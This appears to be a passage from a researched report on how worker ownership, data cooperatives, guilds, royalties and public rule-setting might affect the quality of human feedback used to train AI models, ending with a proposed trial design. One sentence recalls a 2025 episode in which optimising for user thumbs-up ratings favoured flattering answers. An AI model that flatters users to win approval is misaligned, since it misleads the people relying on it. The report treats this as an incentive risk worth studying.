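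*DataBright* (2018) describes a system in which workers own the data they create and get paid every time someone uses it. The paper predicts that this would lead workers to care more about quality and usefulness than about speed. That is plausible if buyers can recognise and choose good data. But buyers who can't tell careful judgments from careless ones will use both, and careless annotators will have more to sell because they work faster.

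### Are workers holding back in practice?

Reports from 2026 offer plenty of evidence that people are anxious about AI, but less that they refuse to let employers record their expertise. *New research suggests smaller paychecks are fueling the AI backlash* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,005 US workers by the company Software Finder. Half described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason. But workers who refuse to use AI tools may still help train them, for example by letting their employer record their screens.

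Some workers accept recording when it comes with extra pay. At a garment factory in Karur, India, 60 of the 200 workers wear cameras, according to Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question*. One man irons clothes for six to eight hours with a camera on his forehead, which adds about ₹10,000 a month to his wages. The firm can keep, copy and sell the video indefinitely. He expects robots to help people rather than replace them, but his contract doesn't guarantee how the firm will use the video.

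His decision is consistent with the model. If 59 colleagues wear cameras too, refusing would cost him the extra pay without keeping his skills out of the data. But he may have agreed just because he needed the money.

A field experiment may soon provide better evidence. In *Creating AI Coworkers*, Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered a study of about 5,000 employees at a large consulting firm, who can train AI agents on their own knowledge. The firm offers half the teams credit for the agents they create, including recognition, help with promotion and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The other teams don't hear about these rewards.

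The firm also tells a random half of the employees that it may combine similar agents and would then divide any credit among the creators in proportion to their contributions. The rest learn that their agents will compete. The survey asks whether people would sign up if a given number of similar colleagues did, to test the idea in the model that one person's willingness to share depends on everyone else's.

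The invitations went out in July 2026, and the registry lists the trial as ongoing, with no results. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expected 10% to 20% of employees, or 500 to 1,000 people, to respond. The main outcome is whether employees sign up, but the researchers also plan to look at how much time and data employees contribute. Even a large effect wouldn't show that ownership was the cause, because the firm offers it together with recognition and promotion.

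### What is one correction worth?

Paying people according to the value of their corrections requires estimating that value. The obvious method is to train the model with and without a correction and measure the difference. For one comparison among 100,000, that difference would usually be smaller than the random variation between two training runs. The method also undervalues corrections when people agree. If two annotators both point out that answer B relied on a foreign rule, removing only one of their corrections changes little, so each appears worthless.

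A fairer method is the *Shapley value*, which averages what a person adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. In the example of the two workers and the $100 system, whoever joins first adds $100 and whoever joins second adds nothing, so each gets credit for $50. But an exact calculation requires training a model on every combination of contributors, which means 1,024 combinations for ten annotators and more than a million for twenty. Approximations take less computation, but an annotator would struggle to check an approximation that set her pay.

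Commercial buyers pay once to own data outright. Policy Circle points out that this saves them from tracking whose work went into which product, which becomes harder once they have mixed recordings and trained a model on them. Some organisations pay royalties when a whole dataset is resold, as the Indian non-profit Karya promises to do. Resales are easier to track, but these royalties don't distinguish careful annotators from careless ones.

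Royalties could lower quality if they depend on volume. An annotator who earns a little each time a developer uses one of her corrections has a reason to submit many small ones, or split one good explanation into five. She would also prefer common subjects to rare ones. A correction about passwords might earn money every week, while one about a regional tenancy law might never earn any, even though few other people could have supplied it.

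A share of revenue can affect honesty as well. If annotators earn more when a model is popular, they have a reason to choose answers that users will like. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 showed that users can like flattery, so an annotator with shares might approve a flattering answer that she would otherwise have rejected. A share of a thousandth of a percent would have only a tiny effect on either her honesty or her care.

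A company that could measure the value of each correction could reward good work with bonuses instead of ownership. The case for ownership is stronger when nobody can measure that value in advance and annotators fear what the company will do later.

Policymakers could respond to that fear without pricing individual corrections. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa proposes that firms that automate work using their employees' data pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. Workers would then have less to lose from teaching an AI. But they would receive the same income whether their corrections were careful, careless or missing, so developers would still need another way to reward care.

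## What have data cooperatives and other collective arrangements shown?

Collective arrangements have helped workers rate one another more accurately, gather evidence about their pay and sell data on their own terms, but none seems to have shown that its members give better preference judgments. In theory, people who own their records together can bargain for more money than people who own them separately, but getting more money for their records doesn't make them compare answers more carefully.

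The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which people rated each other more honestly when the ratings had consequences. Neither experiment gave workers a vote or a share of the profits. The organisations that offer those things mostly handle speech, health records or driving logs, and they rarely publish any measure of their data's quality.

### Who decides and who gets paid

People use "data cooperative" loosely for several kinds of organisation. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, reserve the term for organisations that members join voluntarily and govern democratically, usually with one vote each. Members keep the rights to their own data, and the cooperative manages the pooled data for them.

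In a data trust, trustees make the decisions and must act in the interests of the people the data came from. A data union bargains with outside buyers for better terms. Annotators can also form an ordinary workers' association, which negotiates over wages and conditions while the developer keeps the data. Alternatively, they can work for a non-profit that passes some of its income on to them.

| Arrangement | Who decides how the data is used | Who gets paid |
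|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, by vote | Members, if they vote to share the income, though some cooperatives offer only services |
| Data trust | Trustees, within the terms of the trust | Whoever the terms name, which may be nobody |
| Data union | Members and the buyer, through negotiation | Members, by the buyer |
| Workers' association | The employer or client | Workers, through wages |
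| Non-profit that shares revenue | Its managers and board | Workers, under rules the managers set |

These types of organization overlap in practice. A cooperative that sells its members' data has to bargain like a union, and a non-profit may consult its workers without giving them a vote. But the distinction matters for incentives, because annotators can have a share of the income without a say over the guidelines, or vice versa.

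### What a collective could improve or damage

A group of annotators could encourage more effort by checking one another's work, since experienced annotators can recognise a careless judgment more easily than a client can. A group known for good work can also charge more, so members who share its income have a reason to protect its reputation.

The weakness of a cooperative is free-riding, as it is with shares in a model. If a member of a 200-person cooperative spends an hour checking other people's comparisons and this adds $100 to the price of the batch, her equal share is 50 cents. Appeals to solidarity may not be enough to motivate her, since the one in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment produced no clear gain in accuracy.

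Free-riding can be avoided. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. Communities whose arrangements lasted tended to limit who could join, match what people took to what they contributed, let members change the rules, have members monitor one another, and start with mild penalties. Copying a dataset doesn't deplete it the way fishing depletes a fishery, but someone still has to do the tedious work of checking and documenting it. A cooperative of annotators could follow Ostrom's principles by paying members for reviews and warning careless members before cutting their pay.

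Members could become more honest if they felt safe telling a client that its guidelines made no sense. They could also become less honest, because a members' forum would make it easier to coordinate answers and defeat peer prediction.

A cooperative could recruit people whom commercial brokers miss, such as speakers of a small language. But many members may not vote. If a cooperative has 2,000 members and 5% of them vote, 51 people can set the rules. A campaign group that wanted to influence a model could supply 51 people much more easily than it could persuade the 1,001 needed if everyone voted. Even without a campaign, the members who attend meetings are probably those with the most time and the strongest opinions.

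### Crowd workers who promoted one another

In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) tested peer review in a group modelled on medieval craft guilds. They randomly assigned 300 Mechanical Turk workers to a guild or a comparison group for two weeks. Workers in both groups did small paid tasks on a platform called Daemo and reviewed one another's work.

The reviews had consequences only in the guild. Everybody there started at Level 1, and a worker's level was visible to others. The process worked like this:

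1. The platform picked some of a worker's submissions at random and removed her name.
2. A worker one level above her, whose name she didn't see either, judged whether the work was below, at, above or far above the standard for her level, on a scale from 1 to 4. The reviewer also suggested improvements.
3. The platform averaged her latest ten ratings and moved her up or down if the average crossed a threshold.
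4. Other members reviewed some of the reviews, to discourage unfair ones.

In the comparison group, workers never saw the reviews of their work and had no levels to gain or lose.

Whiting and colleagues planted tasks with known answers to measure each worker's accuracy. In the guild, workers' average ratings correlated with their accuracy at 0.36. In the comparison group the correlation was 0.18, which could have been chance. Guild reviewers were also harsher, giving an average of 2.5 out of 4, compared with the comparison group's 3.0. Workers' approval rates on Mechanical Turk, the usual guide to worker quality, didn't predict accuracy.

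The case for the guild is weaker than those two correlations suggest. A correlation of 0.36 means that ratings accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The difference between 0.36 and 0.18 could be due to chance with groups of this size, and Whiting and colleagues don't report a test of it. The drop in ratings is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from the scale, since reviewers judged promoted workers against a higher standard.

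It is also unclear whether the guild improved its members' work. They were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. They completed fewer tasks each, 87 compared with 113. The paper gives the guild's size as 196 in one place and 104 in another, so it's hard to tell how many people dropped out.

Guild members wrote each other shorter, more practical comments, while workers in the comparison group offered more sympathy, such as replying with hugs when a colleague had a bad day. Most members who discussed the guild liked the idea, but some preferred to work alone, and one complained that Level 2 reviewers were harsh to prove they deserved their rank.

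### Would a guild work for preference judgments?

A guild's reviewers can recognise a wrong answer to a factual question. But if an annotator has chosen the warmer of two replies, a reviewer who prefers the other may conclude that she did bad work. The guild would then promote people for sharing its senior members' taste.

This effect would compound with each round of promotion. Suppose 20% of new annotators have a minority taste, and reviewers are twice as likely to promote someone who shares their taste. If the reviewers at each stage have the same mix of tastes as the people they review, the minority will make up about 14% of the next level and 9% of the level above that, even if nobody intends it. A developer who paid extra for judgments from the top level would get an even less representative sample than it started with.

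The guild could reduce the problem by having annotators explain their choices and asking reviewers to rate only the explanation. A reviewer who hates citations can still see that an annotator checked whether they were real. Reviewers could also mark a judgment as careful but different from their own, so the disagreement wouldn't count against the annotator.

Ten reviews are also far fewer than the hundreds of items an expert check can need. A reviewer learns more from reading an explanation than from seeing only a match or mismatch, but many promotions would still depend on luck.

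Whiting and colleagues also let the guild refuse badly paid work, but their rule allowed a small group to decide for everyone. If 3% of the workers at a level rejected a task, the task disappeared for the whole guild. Level 2 had 30 members at the end of the study, so one of them could have removed a task that everyone else was happy to do. The 3% threshold was an arbitrary choice for a prototype, and a higher one would fix this problem.

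The design also takes 10% of what workers earn on each task to pay for reviews of about one task in ten. An annotator earning $50 an hour would lose $5 of it, so she would need higher pay or steadier work to make up for it.

### Ratings that come back to the rater

Online ratings are usually too generous. A client who gives a bad worker five stars avoids an argument but leaves the next client with poor work. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2019) describes a system designed to make inflated ratings affect the person who gives them. If a client rated a worker highly, that worker got early access to the client's next tasks. If a worker rated a client highly, that client's tasks moved to the top of the worker's list.

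In one experiment, 35 people who had hired crowd workers rated the results of three difficult tasks. For half of them, ratings affected who would do the next task. Everyone then picked the best of three workers ten times, and these choices had no consequences. The researchers checked how many of these choices they could predict from the ratings. They ran a similar test on 42 workers, who rated clients and expected to spend another 15 minutes on tasks sorted by those ratings.

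| People giving ratings | Choices predicted, ordinary ratings | Choices predicted, ratings with consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 35 clients | 3.9 out of 10 | 4.6 out of 10 |
| 42 workers | 4.5 out of 10 | 5.6 out of 10 |

Random guessing would correctly predict 3.3 out of 10, so the clients' ordinary ratings carried very little information. Their ratings improved because the clients became less generous. On average, they gave the top mark to 15.2 out of 21 results when it had no consequences and to 8.7 when it did.

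Another version showed workers how often each client rejected work from people with ratings like theirs. Twelve clients decided whether to accept or reject work that the researchers had already graded. Those who knew about the display made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. Workers paid attention to these rates. When 40 of them chose tasks for 15 minutes, three-quarters of the tasks they completed came from clients with rejection rates of 3% or less.

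These studies were small, and the researchers left out people whose choices were very inconsistent, which probably made the ratings look more informative than they would have been with everyone included. But the participants had no long-term stake in Daemo, and people who did might respond more strongly.

Boomerang tested honesty in a way that suits preference judgments, although it isn't a collective. The researchers compared each person's ratings with their own private choices, so nobody lost out for having unusual tastes. A chatbot developer could similarly tell each user that their ratings will change how the chatbot answers that user. Someone who wants short answers would then have a good reason to say so, even if most people like long ones.

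It would work less well for paid annotators, who may never use the chatbot they are training. It also rewards people for knowing what they like rather than for checking facts. A tenant who is pleased by a confident answer based on foreign law would honestly ask for more answers like it.

### A non-profit that pays royalties

Karya is an Indian non-profit rather than a cooperative, and its managers decide what data to collect and whom to sell it to. It promises workers royalties when it resells their data. Perrigo (2023) reported in Time's *The Workers Behind AI Rarely See Its Rewards* that Karya paid at least $5 an hour, nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, to people who recorded speech and did other tasks on their phones.

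Several of the people who later built Karya ran a two-week study in which low-income people in India typed out handwritten words on cheap smartphones. *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (Chopra et al., 2019) found that the participants got 96.7% of the words right, and that a service using them could match a professional transcription firm. The participants were so keen that the researchers recommended limiting how long people could use the app.

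This is a good reason to hire people whom most brokers overlook, but it isn't evidence for royalties, because the study didn't compare people who would receive them with people who wouldn't. High pay, novelty and the chance to do paid work in their own language could each explain the enthusiasm.

### A cooperative whose members need good corrections

READ-COOP, a cooperative based in Austria, runs Transkribus, software that reads old handwriting. Archives, universities and individual researchers own the cooperative, which grew out of a research project funded by the European Union. It charges for use of the software. platform.coop's *A Silver Buckshot, Not A Silver Bullet* (2024) lists Transkribus among the successes of the cooperative digital economy and says it secured $10 million in funding.

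Transkribus is the closest of these organisations to human feedback in AI. A historian transcribes some pages, or corrects the software's attempt, and the software learns from her text. She has a strong reason to be careful, because she wants the model to read the other 5,000 pages in her archive and careless work would make it worse. Boomerang uses the same idea, and the incentive would work whether or not she owned a share in the cooperative.

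The quality of the result is also easy to measure. Transkribus reports the share of characters that a model gets wrong on pages it didn't train on, a measure with no equivalent for preference judgments. Users can tell from that figure whether the corrections were useful, but not how much of the accuracy is due to cooperative ownership rather than the software, the handwriting or the historian's own interest in the result.

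### Sharing health data without pay

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets people store health data and decide study by study whether researchers may use it. Members have a vote, but MIDATA doesn't pay people for their data, because its founders didn't want money to influence the decision to share. It relies on income from research projects and services.

People can open a MIDATA account without becoming members, which makes joining easy, but the members who vote may be a small and unusual part of the people whose data it holds. Its studies also have the selection bias of any volunteer project, since people who report their hay fever symptoms on a phone every day are unlikely to be typical patients. There seems to be no published comparison of data from MIDATA's account holders with data that similar people gave to an ordinary company or hospital.

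An unpaid cooperative might suit occasional judgments on matters people care about, such as how a chatbot should discuss a cancer diagnosis. It is less likely to supply thousands of comparisons a week, for the same reasons as other volunteer projects.

### Driver's Seat and the difficulty of paying the bills

Driver's Seat was a driver-owned cooperative for people who worked through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. According to the DRK Foundation, which supports social enterprises, it began in 2019, gave drivers an app that used their pooled data to show them how to earn more, and offered the data for sale to local and state governments for planning and policy. Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021) adds that the app was free for drivers and that the cooperative sold only aggregate data.

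By March 2024 the Platform Co-op Directory listed the cooperative as being in a phase of "reflection and introspection", with ten members. That number may leave out drivers who used the app without formally joining. Hsieh, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability*, say that the cooperative had come under the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research project with ties to Princeton University. A Princeton thesis, *Designing for Efficiency* (2025), describes an app that had not been regularly updated since its launch and no longer fully met drivers' needs.

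Nobody seems to have published a full account of what went wrong. The directory lists two challenges, finding funding and competing for market share, and they probably reinforced each other. A city learns little from the records of a few dozen drivers, so it has no reason to pay much for them. Without that income, the cooperative can't improve the app enough to attract thousands more drivers. Investors who might cover the early losses usually want control in return, which a cooperative can't give them.

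Other cooperatives have had similar trouble. According to platform.coop, Austin Robey, who co-founded the musicians' cooperative platform Ampled, argued after it closed that such businesses need to offer something valuable and stop relying on virtue signalling. This is good advice for a cooperative of annotators too, because a developer will compare its judgments with those of Mercor or Surge and may not pay extra just because the annotators have a vote in how it is run.

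### Forty-five drivers and 76,000 trips

Pooled data can be useful without making money. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado drivers' union that wanted to know how much of each fare the platforms kept. The union had failed to get a transparency law passed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies because only the companies had figures.

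The researchers and the union chose the question together. Members first wanted to study misleading bonus offers, but these appeared for only 15 to 30 seconds, often while people were driving, so recording them would have been dangerous. The group decided to study the platform's share of the fare instead. The tool collected drivers' past trip records automatically, which saved them from taking hundreds of screenshots.

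Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed data on more than 76,000 trips. Organisers said the results helped shape a Colorado law and get it passed in 2024. This is their own assessment, and other factors may also have helped the law pass, but the union clearly got results it could use.

The accuracy of FairFare's data didn't depend on drivers' effort, because platforms had already recorded the trips, but the sample could still be unrepresentative. Drivers supplied an average of about 1,700 trips each, which gives a detailed picture of only 45 people. If union supporters work longer hours than other drivers or work in different places, collecting another thousand trips from each of the 45 won't correct the result. A cooperative that collected 76,000 comparisons from 45 annotators would have the same problem.

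Calacci and colleagues were still maintaining the tool in 2025. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *FairFare* (2025) entry, last changed in July 2026, marks the project as "put to rest" but gives no reason.

### Mozilla's market for datasets

Mozilla Data Collective is the newest of these bodies and has the most funding. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, introduced it in November 2025, and it became a separate British company with a social mission in May 2026. By then, the Mozilla Foundation (2026) had committed up to $10 million and spent half of it, and more than 190 organisations had shared over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages. The datasets include oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and newspapers in Romansh, a language of Switzerland.

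Despite its name, it works more like a marketplace than a cooperative. Organisations, which can be cooperatives, trusts or ordinary companies, upload datasets and decide who may use them and on what terms. The marketplace has a company board, and Mozilla lists a former Mozilla Foundation board member as one of its members.

Sellers on Mozilla Data Collective have been able to charge since 30 July 2026. They set the price and keep all of it, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%. If a language institute sells a speech collection, the speakers get whatever the institute has agreed to pay them, which could be nothing. Karya and Pangeanic, a commercial data company, were among the first sellers to join (Pangeanic, 2026).

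The marketplace could make training data more representative, because small communities can now offer material that developers wouldn't otherwise find. But it gives individual contributors no direct reason to be careful, and an organisation offered a high price might collect more recordings than it can check. Pangeanic acknowledges that buyers still have to inspect and clean what they get, and that recordings with the same language label can differ greatly in dialect and in who is speaking.

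Mozilla Data Collective describes its datasets as high-quality, but it hasn't published a comparison with similar data from elsewhere. It is also too early to judge the business, because paid sales began about four months ago and there are no published figures for sellers' earnings.

### Do people want a collective to look after their data?

Hartman, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Public perceptions of good data management*, asked people in the UK to choose between different ways of managing personal data. People disliked the usual arrangement, in which companies control the data, and preferred various kinds of data trust to it. But they liked three other options more: controlling the data themselves, having a regulator oversee its use, and being able to opt out.

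Cullen and colleagues surveyed American workers and similarly found that more of them supported individual ownership than collective ownership. It makes sense that people would rather decide for themselves than trust a committee they have never met. But individual control takes time, and someone who wants to approve every use of her data may stop reading the requests after the first dozen, as people do with an AI agent's requests for permission.

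Surveys like these can suggest who would join a cooperative, but they can't show whether members would vote or judge anything more carefully after joining.

### When the public writes the rules

A developer can also let people choose the principles a model should follow and leave the individual judgments to an AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this with about 1,000 Americans chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region.

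Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then kept those with support across the two groups of opinion that Polis had identified. The score for each statement is roughly

share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree

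Suppose group 1 contains 80% of the participants. A statement with 95% support in group 1 and 40% in group 2 has 84% support overall but scores only 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40). A statement with 65% support in both groups scores 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65). This scoring method stops a large group from outvoting a small one, though it also favours statements that nobody strongly objects to.

About half of the ideas in the public's list of principles were also in the list that Anthropic's staff had written. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each list. An AI compared possible answers and chose the one that better followed the principles, so no participant judged any of the answers used in training.

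The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including age, disability and race.

This is encouraging because letting the public write the rules didn't make the model noticeably worse at anything the researchers measured. But they compared only one public list with one company list, so the result doesn't show that a representative group writes better rules than another group would. The lower bias could have come from a few statements about fairness. The researchers also had to make many choices, such as which statements counted as duplicates and how to turn the statements into instructions.

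The participants couldn't see how Anthropic applied their principles or change them afterwards, so the project consulted them without giving them ownership. It does suggest a useful division of work, where a representative group settles the contested questions once and trained annotators apply the answers to thousands of cases, though the annotators would still need a reason to be careful.

### What organised data workers want

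Workers' associations ask for better working conditions rather than ownership. Kenya's Data Labelers Association, founded by data workers, campaigns for better pay, proper contracts and mental health support. In the United States, the Communications Workers of America has criticised unpaid training and waiting time. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, an international research project, data workers investigate conditions in their own workplaces. By March 2026 its website listed inquiries by 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany.

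Some of these demands could improve feedback as a side effect. An annotator who is paid to read the guidelines is more likely to finish them. A contract that requires the company to give a reason before dropping an annotator might also protect someone who honestly disagrees with her reviewer. But if a contract made it very hard to drop anyone, annotators on flat pay would lose one of their few reasons to be careful.

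Associations can also share information that individual workers don't have. Turkopticon, an independent website, let Mechanical Turk workers review the people who hired them, so others could avoid clients who rejected good work. No published work compares labels made before and after a group of annotators organised, or labels from workplaces with and without an association.

### The trial nobody has run

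None of these projects measured whether a collective arrangement improves preference judgments about AI. Boomerang came closest by testing whether ratings matched people's private preferences, but its participants rated workers and clients rather than AI outputs. Crowd Guilds measured accuracy on tasks with right answers. Transkribus measures errors in reading handwriting. Collective Constitutional AI measured a finished model, and the judgments used to train it came from another model.

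A good trial would have to separate money from control, because a cooperative offers both. A developer could recruit 600 annotators, divide them into 40 groups of 15, and randomly give each group one of four arrangements:

| | No vote | Vote on guidelines and checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pay** | 10 groups | 10 groups |
| **Lower fixed pay plus a share of revenue** | 10 groups | 10 groups |

All four groups would receive the same average pay and judge the same pairs of answers. If the voting groups did better than the others whether or not they shared revenue, their control over the guidelines would be the likely cause. The developer would have to keep the original guidelines for a common set of test items, since a group that voted for easier rules might otherwise look more careful than it was.

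The trial would have to assign whole groups because people can't vote alone. This makes it less precise than it looks. Members of a group influence one another, so 15 people in the same group provide less information than 15 strangers. If 5% of the variation in quality came from differences between groups, the 600 annotators would be worth about 350 independent ones:

600 / (1 + 14 × 0.05) = 353

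The developer could measure effort with disguised golden questions and repeated items. To test honesty, it could ask people to make some choices in private, as in Boomerang, and compare them with the judgments they submitted to their group. To check representativeness, it would record who turned down each arrangement, who left and who voted, then compare the groups' choices with those of a random sample of the model's users. It could also train a reward model on each arrangement's judgments and ask new users to judge the answers on which the reward models disagreed.

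If each annotator worked 20 hours at $50 an hour, the wages would come to $600,000, not much more than one of the small data contracts that Lambert describes. Those hours should be spread over several months, because the novelty of voting might make people more careful for the first few weeks, and a developer would need to know what happens once most members have stopped voting.
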